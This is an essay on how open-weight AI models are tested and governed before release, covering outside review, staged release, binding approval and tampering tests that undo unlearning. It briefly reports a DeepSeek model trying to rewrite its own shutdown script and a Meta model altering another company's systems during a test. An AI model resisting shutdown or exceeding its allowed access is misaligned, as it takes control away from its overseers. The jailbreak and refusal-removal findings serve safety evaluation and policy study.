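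Meta's conclusion may still be right, since someone looking for a model to turn into a weapon would probably start with gpt-oss, which scored higher on most of these tests and was already public. But Wallace and colleagues point out that models with similar scores may differ in how easily people can fine-tune them, and Meta did not measure this. Method reviews are most useful for catching this kind of error. An outside reviewer with a brief like METR's would very likely have questioned the assumption, and could have done so just by reading the test plan.

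Apertus is a family of open models from a project led by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The project released version 1.5 in October 2026 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that for every model the team was considering for release, it also made a version without refusals and tested it alongside the ordinary one.

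This shows what a model already knows, but not what further training could add. For its weapons tests, the team also assumed that the attacker was a moderately skilled person working at home. It excluded making biological and nuclear weapons, which it considered beyond such a person's means and a concern mainly for more powerful models. The versions without refusals produced realistic-looking recipes for other weapons, but none that the team examined contained enough information to build a weapon, or anything not already on the web.

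The ordinary models' refusals were not very strong either. In a standard test of harmful requests and jailbreaks, about 27% of attempts succeeded against the smaller model and 29% against the larger. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against misuse is the models' limited ability. Publishing the weights does not remove that defence, but a more capable successor would not have it.

### Outsiders who hold the model

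The Apertus team also gave outside evaluators early access to the models, including the versions without refusals. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested how useful the models were for hacking. Spiez Lab, which belongs to the Swiss civil protection office, looked at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the defence department's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk. Orange found the models of limited use to attackers, and much less useful than other common open-weight models. The Apertus models also didn't follow required output formats reliably enough for automated attacks.

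An evaluator who has the model can check things that a reader of the test plan must take on trust. METR could judge whether OpenAI's planned attack was sensible, but it could not confirm from the documents it read that the company carried out the attack well or scored it correctly. SecureBio did part of that checking by testing the modified gpt-oss itself. The tested model may also differ from the published one. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss, which they describe as similar in ability to the final one. For the model card, OpenAI used the release version, and o3 comes out ahead on the tacit-knowledge test there as well. The difference between the two versions is small, but a reviewer needs access to both to establish that.

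A month before the Apertus models were released, 15 organisations received the weights to check whether the models would work properly in practice. They found problems that the project's own testing had missed. One company, OnPrem.ai, found that a version of the larger model would call an outside tool and then invent the tool's answer. It traced this to a faulty configuration, which the Apertus team corrected before the release. The organisations were checking reliability, not dangerous abilities, but the case shows that a developer can miss a fault that would not appear in any description of its testing method.

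The outside evaluators could not stop the release. Xu and colleagues describe the team's own manual evaluation as "blocking", because a single risk that was both likely and severe could have prevented publication. The decision-makers received the safety lead's recommendation and the full evaluation report. The team itself judged that Orange's findings were not serious enough to block the models. It also published the models before it had finished adding one planned benchmark, which covered risks in how people relate to AI systems. The team keeps its manual evaluation criteria private on the grounds that they could help malicious users, but it offers its pre-release report on request.

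A developer that tests honestly and accepts outside criticism can learn a lot about its model before publishing it. OpenAI's tests were more demanding than Meta's, and the reviewers improved them. But OpenAI, Meta and the Apertus team all concluded that their models were safe enough to publish, so these cases don't show what a developer would do after a bad result. OpenAI's delay in July suggests that it would accept a short postponement, which is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a release.

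METR proposes that developers give concrete thresholds to the public or outside reviewers before testing begins. The reviewers would then know if a model had crossed a threshold, even if the developer decided to publish it. They would also need the right to say so without the developer's approval.

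## The case for independent testing and staged release

A developer that followed METR's advice would still expand access from a handful of testers to the public in a single day. Supporters of staged release want developers to widen access in steps, with independent tests between the steps and the public download last.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint framework from November 2026 by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. It distinguishes ordinary users, who run whatever they can download, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and attackers with the resources of an AI developer. Publishing the weights, it explains, gives all these groups the model at once. A staged release lets the developer give some groups access before others.

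Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026) gives the fullest account of the steps. The American company, led by Mira Murati, had just published its first open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The paper's rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025), by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, similarly proposes that openness should depend on demonstrated safety, and that developers of the most capable models should have a "staged-release playbook" ready. The UK AI Security Institute also recommends staged release, with monitoring at each step, but its researchers list it as one of several helpful measures and count full-access audits and careful selection of training data among the most important.

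### What each step can reveal

The developer begins with internal tests. Thinking Machines tested Inkling's knowledge of weapons and hacking and its ability to use that knowledge. It also tried harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages, along with harmless requests that looked similar. It then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than existing open models. The developer keeps the weights to itself during this step, but it finds only the dangers it thinks to look for.

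Vetted evaluators bring skills the developer may lack. Four organisations tested Inkling early: Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at vulnerable users, FAR.AI at weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research at sabotage and hidden scheming by the model. Evaluators who can see inside the model can also learn why a safeguard fails. Thinking Machines cites research on open weights that found refusals depend on a single direction in a model's internal activity and are concentrated in the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer. An evaluator who could only send prompts would see the model refuse but wouldn't learn how easily the refusal could be removed.

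Evaluators mostly use prepared tasks, whereas defenders can try the model on the systems they protect. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. A benchmark can show that a model finds flaws, but not how many it will find in one hospital's software or how long the repairs will take. Thinking Machines would also let vetted defenders fine-tune the model, which would help them build better tools and would presumably give an early hint of how much attackers could gain from similar training.

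Hosted access then brings in the general public, who will use the model in ways no tester planned for, and the developer can watch for patterns of misuse. Thinking Machines adds hosted fine-tuning, in which customers supply their own data and training methods while the weights remain on the company's servers. It says this captures most of the benefits of openness, though it has a commercial interest in that view because it sells such a service, Tinker. Hosted fine-tuning does let a developer see what happens when many people modify its model.

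Publishing the weights shows how people use a model without supervision, but by then the developer can't act on much of what it learns. The Centre for Future Generations therefore proposes adding a restricted release for some models, in which only researchers with verified credentials can download the weights. The medical databases dbGaP and UK Biobank limit access to sensitive data in a similar way.

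Governments have also used the early steps of staged release for closed models. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Because the model was closed, OpenAI did not have to decide when to publish its weights.

Thinking Machines skipped most of the steps when it released Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the weights were already on Hugging Face when the model became available on Tinker on 15 July. Thinking Machines had concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models, so publishing it at once was consistent with the company's rule. The release is an example of testing before publication, but it provides little evidence about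 how well staging works.

It also shows how loosely the word "independent" can be used. The developer chose the testers and summarised their findings without giving scores. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than those he had come to expect from American labs. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Testers could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would exclude them next time. The board could also admit critics whom a developer would never invite.

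### What waiting is worth

A hypothetical example shows when testing before release is worthwhile. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of enabling harm valued at 1,000 units. The expected harm is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units. If testing would catch half of such cases in time to stop the release, it would prevent 10 units of harm on average. Testing first is then worthwhile if the losses from delay and from wrongly withholding harmless models average less than 10 units in total. The same finding made after publication would prevent almost none of the harm.

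Even a low rate of false alarms can cancel out that 10, because 98% of the models in this example are harmless. Suppose that publishing a harmless model is worth 150, that the loss from delay is 4, and that the tests wrongly block 3% of harmless models. The loss from false alarms is then 0.98 × 0.03 × 150, or about 4.4. The total loss is about 8.4, which is less than 10, so testing is still worthwhile. If the tests block 5% of harmless models, the total rises to about 11.4 and testing does more harm than good.

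The same arithmetic limits the number of steps. If each new step catches half of the dangerous cases the earlier ones missed, the first saves 10, the second 5 and the third 2.5. If every step costs 4, the developer should take two and then publish. In practice the steps would test for different things, so the savings wouldn't fall by exactly half each time, but a long sequence of similar tests is hard to justify.

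Nobody can measure the 2% or the 1,000 with much confidence, so the example is more useful for showing what changes the amount testing saves. If a similar model is already public and the new one adds only 100 of harm, testing saves 1 instead of 10. If instead the developer would ignore half of the warnings, testing saves 5.

Staging also has an advantage over postponing the release, because most people can use the hosted model during testing. Each week of delay then deprives them only of what downloading the model would add. This doesn't help people whom the host excludes or who can't send their data to an outside company.

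### GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. The aim, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), was to allow time between releases to study risks and benefits. Each release was irreversible, but until November OpenAI was still holding back a stronger model.

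Four research organisations studied the largest version of GPT-2 before its release. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text on a scale up to 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and the small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI saw "no strong evidence of misuse" during the nine-month staged release.

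The delay produced knowledge about the model, but it is much harder to say whether it prevented any harm, because little misuse appeared at any model size and other groups were able to replicate GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, although none had published a version of the largest size. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

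Other developers have had less control over the timing of release. Stability AI began by hosting its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### What hosted use can hide

Hosted users reach the model through the developer's filters, which can make it look safer than the weights alone. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that in Concordia AI's tests in late 2026, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with filters active and 40% without them. A developer that relied on hosted use would have seen a rate close to the lower figure. Someone planning an attack also has good reason to wait until they can download the model and run it unmonitored. A few months of hosting without incident may therefore be very weak evidence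 about deliberate misuse.

This is a serious objection to treating hosted access as the final test, but supporters of staged release don't have to do that. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a new policy that requires the company to test candidates for open release without the safeguards of its hosted service. The developer can run such tests, including on versions fine-tuned for harmful tasks, while the public uses the hosted version.

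Hosted fine-tuning closes some of the gap, because users can discover that ordinary training on their own data weakens a safeguard, and the host can see it happen. Tse and colleagues note that these services can also override a closed model's guardrails, so the host has to supervise them. That supervision makes hosted fine-tuning safer, but it also discourages the people whose modifications matter most. Hosted fine-tuning is good for finding faults that ordinary users run into, but reviewers still need tampering tests to learn what an attacker could do.

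### When the next step becomes automatic

Once a developer has announced a staged release that ends with publishing the weights, customers expect the weights and employees plan for their publication. Each test then becomes a step to complete, whatever the results.

The release of GPT-2 gives some support to this worry. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or misuse of the version already public, could still change its plan. In November it released the last version, although other developers had released larger models in the meantime. One of its reasons was to finish the process itself, to give the AI community "a test case of a full staged release process". OpenAI also looked at the evidence, which favoured release, so we can't tell from this case whether it would have stopped if the evidence had been unfavourable.

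Inkling-Small followed a similar path. Thinking Machines previewed it on 15 July 2026 while testing continued, and Willison quotes the company's promise to release the weights "once that work is complete". That promise depended only on finishing the tests, whatever the results. The company had published the weights by the end of the month. It says that its stages do not automatically end in publication, but admits that it hasn't worked out what evidence should justify the next step or what should pause the sequence. It plans to publish criteria and stop conditions later. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a model moved to the next stage because of its test results or because the time for testing ran out.

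One way to prevent this is to require a new decision before the weights are published. Under the policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, approval to host a model does not cover publishing its weights. An ethics committee must separately approve publication for any model that equals or exceeds the strongest open model in one of four areas of risk. The committee has at least seven members from the company's own teams and invites outside experts when necessary, according to 刘 (Liu) (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. This gives the committee a clear opportunity to refuse, but its members work for the developer. The policy's status is also unclear, because the document was no longer on the company's website a day after DeepSeek published it, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) noted in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

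Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever a model's training, tools or mode of release changes materially. Making a hosted model available for download is such a change. The developer could start from results that were good enough for the hosted model, but would have to explain why they still applied without filters or monitoring.

### When a temporary hold never ends

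Supporters of open weights have the opposite fear, that a developer will delay release indefinitely. A developer that hosts a model earns money from it, and no rival can sell the same model while the weights stay private. The developer can keep finding reasons for more tests until the model is obsolete, without ever announcing that the hold is permanent.

The Centre for Future Generations partly concedes the point. It asks whether some models will become too capable to be opened safely to any degree, leaving most of the world without access to them, and it sees this as a natural consequence of a robust policy. Tse and colleagues put more weight on the options between refusal and publication. For models in the middle of their three risk categories, these include access for vetted researchers and hosting "while weight release is evaluated". These arrangements let people use a model during a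 hold, but they also make a long hold easier for the developer to accept.

Staged release has a mixed record. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in 2026 after giving vetted security partners early access. OpenAI kept its promise to publish GPT-2, ending the hold after nine months, but it published no more language model weights until gpt-oss, almost six years later.

Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve. Its marginal risk also falls as other developers catch up. Both are reasons to review a hold after a fixed time. The developer could set a review date when the hold begins, and on that date either publish the weights or give current evidence for keeping them private. It could still keep the model closed, but to call the hold temporary it would have to say what it was waiting for.

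## The case for binding approval

Under staged release, the developer still decides whether to publish. It can invite testers, set review dates and announce criteria, and still release the weights against everyone's advice. Supporters of binding approval think a public authority should be able to block the release. Some want to ban publication of any model that fails a review, while others would let an agency or a court block publication only under listed conditions.

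### A ban on models that fail

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes banning open models as a category. But he argues that a mandatory review has no force unless the government also bans the models that fail it. He gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a cybersecurity test through a testing company's configuration mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt version 1.2 from tests that 1.1 would face.

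MacCarthy rejects the usual objection that nobody can enforce such a ban because people who ignore the law will download the weights anyway. Those people would still need somewhere to get the weights and something to run them on. Most would turn to a platform such as Hugging Face or to servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law reaches all of these companies. A banned model would still circulate illegally, as illegal weapons do, but it would be harder to find and ordinary companies would avoid it.

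How well this works depends on the model's size. Most people would have to rent processors to run a very large model, and a cloud provider could refuse them. But the provider would first have to know what its customers were running, which is hard if they have renamed or modified the model. A small model runs on a personal computer, without a cloud provider. Legitimate US businesses are also unlikely to be the ones who misuse a model, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, in which he opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open models.

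Both points are reasons to act before publication, when only the developer has the weights and a single order covers every copy. Orders to hosting platforms and cloud providers are a useful backup against leaks and foreign uploads. MacCarthy doesn't define what counts as failing, which matters because a model that passes with its refusals in place may be dangerous without them.

### Proposals from the developers

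OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed federal laws in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews OpenAI's blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy group. The blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

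Khan objects that an evaluator who can't withhold permission is not really a gate. The deadline makes this worse, because "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest". Disclosure and the threat of lawsuits would still put pressure on a developer, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan also notes that the blueprint's incident-reporting rules assume the developer can observe how people use the model, which it can't do once the weights are public.

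Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, instead set out ways for a government to block or deter dangerous releases. An agency would look for four failures:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluation.
- The evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in use.

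The agency could then seek fines, a halt to the developer's further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

This design suits hosted models better than open ones. A developer must provide a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks, when it deploys the model. It must also provide a wider risk report every six months. The agency might therefore first see the evidence on release day. It could still restrict a hosted model the following week, but the law would need to require a waiting period before open weights are published.

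The framework also covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A smaller company could publish equally capable weights without having to meet the framework's requirements. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense than one based on training compute.

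Amodei went further in July, calling for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. In August he said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). His latest plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The list doesn't mention open weights. He introduces the first principle as a requirement on "commercially released models", which may or may not include weights that a company gives away. Given his July statement, he probably means to include them, but a bill would have to do so explicitly.

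Anthropic has already had trouble turning its ideas into a bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise a leaked draft after safety advocates complained it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and want legislation, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may not be receptive.

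### What the law already allows

The European Union comes closest to having a binding power. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts developers from most technical documentation if they publish their weights under a free and open-source licence, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

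These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to do so. It calls for independent external evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. For open weights, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to users, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

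Developers don't need the Commission's permission to publish a model, but the Commission can tell them to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine them if they refuse. If the weights are open, this power is fully useful only before release. The Commission may be able to act in time, because developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold.

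American state laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, which is in force, and New York's RAISE Act require developers to test their models and publish the results along with their safety practices. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes a government power to block a model as going beyond existing law and the proposals then before Congress.

US export controls have mostly not covered published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that technology counts as published when anyone can get it and pass it on without restriction. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to upload them for anyone to download. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang,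 2026) reports that the government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If the weights had been public, people could have kept running their own copies after Anthropic shut down its service.

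China has encouraged open weights, but its officials are considering limits. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Cheung and Wang describe a three-tier proposal by the legal scholar Chen Bing. Developers would register basic open-source technology with the regulator, submit frontier technology to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep the most sensitive technology closed. China's standards committee TC260 recommends a softer approach, in which developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks and define prohibited uses, according to Tse and colleagues.

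On 16 October, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require a licence to export the other 26 (Token Runner, *Beijing's Turn*, 2026). The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). It would also cover malicious-code generation, while exporting vulnerability-discovery technology would require a licence (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the proposal as a potential shift in China's long embrace of open-weight models.

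China's draft controls distinguish between transferring a technology and giving access to a service, and leave some services outside the controls on large models (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026). If officials treated publishing weights as a transfer, a Chinese company could keep selling hosted access abroad but might need a licence to publish the same model. The final list was still pending in late October, although exporters of some of the technologies already had to register in advance. Observers have expected a crackdown since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, found that open releases had continued.

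### How the decision could work

After the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States was now able and willing to stop a model. It had not settled who should make that decision, what evidence should trigger it, or how the public would know it was justified. The two companies' proposals answer some of these questions:

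| Question | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the model? | CAISI | The developer and an independent evaluator |
| Who can stop a release? | Nobody but the developer | An agency, or a court at the agency's request |
| On what grounds? | None | Four listed failures |
| What if the reviewer is late? | The developer may release | No deadline |
| What appeal is there? | None needed | Fast-tracked court review |

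For open weights, combining a mandatory waiting period with court review would work better than using either alone. A law could forbid publication of a covered model until a fixed period had passed, while an agency reviewed the evidence. If the agency and the developer disagreed, a court would decide. Anthropic lists court enforcement as one safeguard against overreach, along with provisional orders that lapse if a court does not uphold them.

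The developer and the agency could share the burden of proof. The developer would have to show that it ran the required tests and gave the evaluators enough time and access, since it controls all the evidence on those points. The agency would then have to show that publication posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Under Anthropic's wording, a model is judged with its safeguards in use. That would need to change, because users can remove the safeguards from open weights. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter triggers for testing open models for the same reason.

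The review period should start when the agency receives a complete submission. Otherwise a developer could use up most of it by supplying the weights late. The June order's 30 days and the EU code's 20-day testing period suggest a realistic length, though the tests might take longer.

Silence from the agency is harder to deal with. An overworked agency would let models through unexamined if silence counted as permission, as OpenAI proposes, but could block a model indefinitely without giving a reason if silence counted as refusal. Khan suggests a time-limited extension. For example, the agency could have 30 days, extend once by 15, and then have to file a case or let the developer publish. If it filed, a judge could hold the weights back for another 14 days while considering whether to continue the block. The longest delay without a court's decision on the evidence would then be 59 days.

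A developer should be able to appeal a refusal quickly. A refusal also needs a review date, as a developer's own temporary hold does, and should expire unless the agency renews it. To decide on renewal, the agency would have to check whether someone else had published a similar model or defenders had fixed the flaws the refused model could exploit.

Evaluators' independence from developers depends mostly on money, careers and freedom to publish. Anthropic would exclude evaluators with a financial interest in the developer and let the rest publish their disagreements, subject to confidentiality. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them to developers at random in high-stakes cases, so that companies can't choose a lenient one. Khan questions whether private evaluators are needed, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government could test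 their models itself. The government would still have to hire people who had worked for those companies, so it would need rules on conflicts of interest. Khan adds that the public body should have the final say over its test methods, because whoever writes a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous.

Independence from the government may be harder to achieve. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order against Anthropic. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI's director report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another senior official. This would give the centre more influence within government, but also bring its findings closer to the people who negotiate with AI companies. Publishing the findings when the Secretary receives them would make them harder to alter or suppress.

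Any of this would cost far more than CAISI's $10 million a year. Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, implies spending of about $100 million a year. At that level, expert staff and classified computing would be scarcer than ordinary computing power.

### Foreign releases

An American refusal does not stop a Chinese company from publishing. The June order gave Z.ai a selling point. Within days the company released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model customers could run without worrying about borders, according to Lawfare. Japan's Sakana similarly promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

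MacCarthy would require all models sold in the United States, foreign or domestic, to comply with US safety rules. He thinks this would give the United States more leverage in seeking Chinese cooperation. The requirement might influence a company that wants American customers, but not one that is content to upload its weights and sell elsewhere. Amodei admits that testing would need to be global to be effective, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. China's draft controls offer some support for this hope, but a rule meant to keep technology in China could still leave foreign governments with no say over safety.

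Until there is an agreement, an American authority would have to compare each model with what foreign developers had already published or were about to publish. Hedlin notes that open models are only months behind closed ones in cyber capability, so a refusal based on cyber risk would often delay the risk by little more than that. Defenders may or may not be able to use those months, but cyber risk would rarely justify a refusal that lasted for years.

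### Political abuse

A government that can block a model for being dangerous might also block it because it dislikes the developer. The June episode gives critics some reason to worry. Anthropic had given officials an early look at its model and worked with them to reduce the risks, and the department imposed the controls anyway, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The stated concern, the models' hacking ability, was legitimate. But the department had removed the controls by early July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), and there was no public standard for judging either decision.

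The danger is greater in countries where the government already controls the press. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open weights as a vital tool for activists fighting authoritarian rule. An activist can run a downloaded model without telling a company, and no government can order a company to cut off access. A licensing law could let an authoritarian government keep these models from its citizens.

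Anthropic's safeguards address part of this by limiting the agency to the four listed failures and requiring it to treat equally capable models alike. These rules would prevent an openly political refusal, but they would be less effective against an agency that investigated a disfavoured company more thoroughly than its rivals or took the full review period every time. Published decisions and review times would help outsiders notice such a pattern.

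The risk of abuse exists even without a law, since the government acted against Anthropic without one designed for the purpose. A narrow statute could leave officials with less discretion than they have now if it replaced their improvised powers instead of adding to them.

### Free speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government order that blocks publication in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

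The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), in which a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected expression and that the government's export licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules. A developer could cite the panel's reasoning, but it rested partly on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to express ideas to each other. Nobody reads billions of weights that way, so a court might treat them more like a machine than a book, though researchers do study weights and share findings about them.

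If weights counted as speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) would be a useful guide. The Supreme Court struck down a law that required cinemas to get a censor's approval before showing a film. It held that a censor must carry the burden of proof, approve the film or go to court within a short fixed period, and hold the film back only briefly while the court promptly decides. An agency bound by similar rules could still stop a dangerous model, but it would need good evidence and enough staff to work quickly.

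### Blame for harm and blame for delay

If an authority approves a model that later helps someone attack a hospital, everyone will know which officials signed the approval. If it delays a harmless model, the losses are spread across companies and researchers who may never know what they missed. Drug regulators have a similar incentive to delay, because a patient harmed by an approved drug is much easier to identify than one who would have benefited from a delayed drug.

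The earlier example of testing before release can show how large this effect is. Suppose again that publishing a harmless model is worth 150 units and publishing a dangerous one causes harm of 1,000. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, publication is worthwhile on average when (1 − p) × 150 is greater than p × 1,000, which means p must be below about 13%. Now suppose that officials count all of the harm but only a tenth of the lost benefit. They will compare (1 − p) × 15 with p × 1,000 and refuse any model whose risk is above about 1.5%. A model with a 2% risk would then stay private, although publishing it would be worth 127 units on average.

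More testing doesn't correct officials' bias toward refusal, because they are weighing the results wrongly. They could be required to estimate the harm from delay in every refusal and defend that estimate before a judge, who is less likely to be blamed for a later attack. Expiry dates on refusals would also help, since officials would have to justify each renewal.

AI regulators may face more pressure to approve than drug regulators do. The Trump administration wants American models to lead the world and has left open weights out of its own review. An official who delayed a popular American model while Chinese competitors gained users could expect angry calls from the White House as well as the developer. Whether the pressure to approve is stronger than the pressure to be cautious would probably change with each administration and after each serious incident.

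## Whether tests can predict what modified copies will do

Reviewers must decide whether to approve a model by testing it before publication, but other people will then change it. Supporters and opponents of review disagree first about how well these tests predict what modified copies will do. If a month of testing gives a good estimate of the worst that those copies will do, the results are worth waiting for. If it doesn't, supporters of immediate publication can argue that the testing achieves nothing, and supporters of binding approval can argue that a reassuring result doesn't justify publishing.

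Most people who download a model will never try to make it dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. A reviewer therefore has to estimate how dangerous the most dangerous copy will be, which is harder than estimating what a typical copy will do.

### Why prompting gives only a lower limit

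Testers usually examine a language model by writing prompts and judging the answers. Suppose they write a thousand requests for help with a weapon, and the most useful answer they get is vague. This shows that the model can be at least that harmful, but it could be more harmful, because a request they didn't think of might get a more useful answer. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so nobody can try them all.

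Testers try a set of attacks on a model and record the highest score it reaches on a dangerous task. The true worst case is the highest score that any possible attack could produce. Because testers try only some of the possible attacks, the highest score they record can equal the true worst case but never exceed it.

With open weights, the possible attacks include every change that anyone can make to the model. Besides fine-tuning, Tse and colleagues list steering (altering the model's internal activity while it runs), pruning (deleting some of the weights), distillation (training another model on its output) and several more. They conclude that a developer must consider a range of possible variants. A tampering test adds some of these changes to the set being tested. This usually raises the lower limit a long way, but it doesn't produce an upper limit, because testers leave most possible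 changes untried.

### What tampering brings out

In February 2025, Che and colleagues compared attacks that change only a model's prompt with attacks that change the model itself. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a finished model to lose chosen knowledge, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. The methods targeted knowledge of biology that could be used in weapons. The team saved eight versions from each method and added one that another team had published, for a total of 65 models. They then tried 11 attacks on each model, five on the prompt and six on the model itself.

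They scored the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Guessing gives about 25%. These are the results for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods, in per cent:

| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70 | 75 | 71 |
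| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

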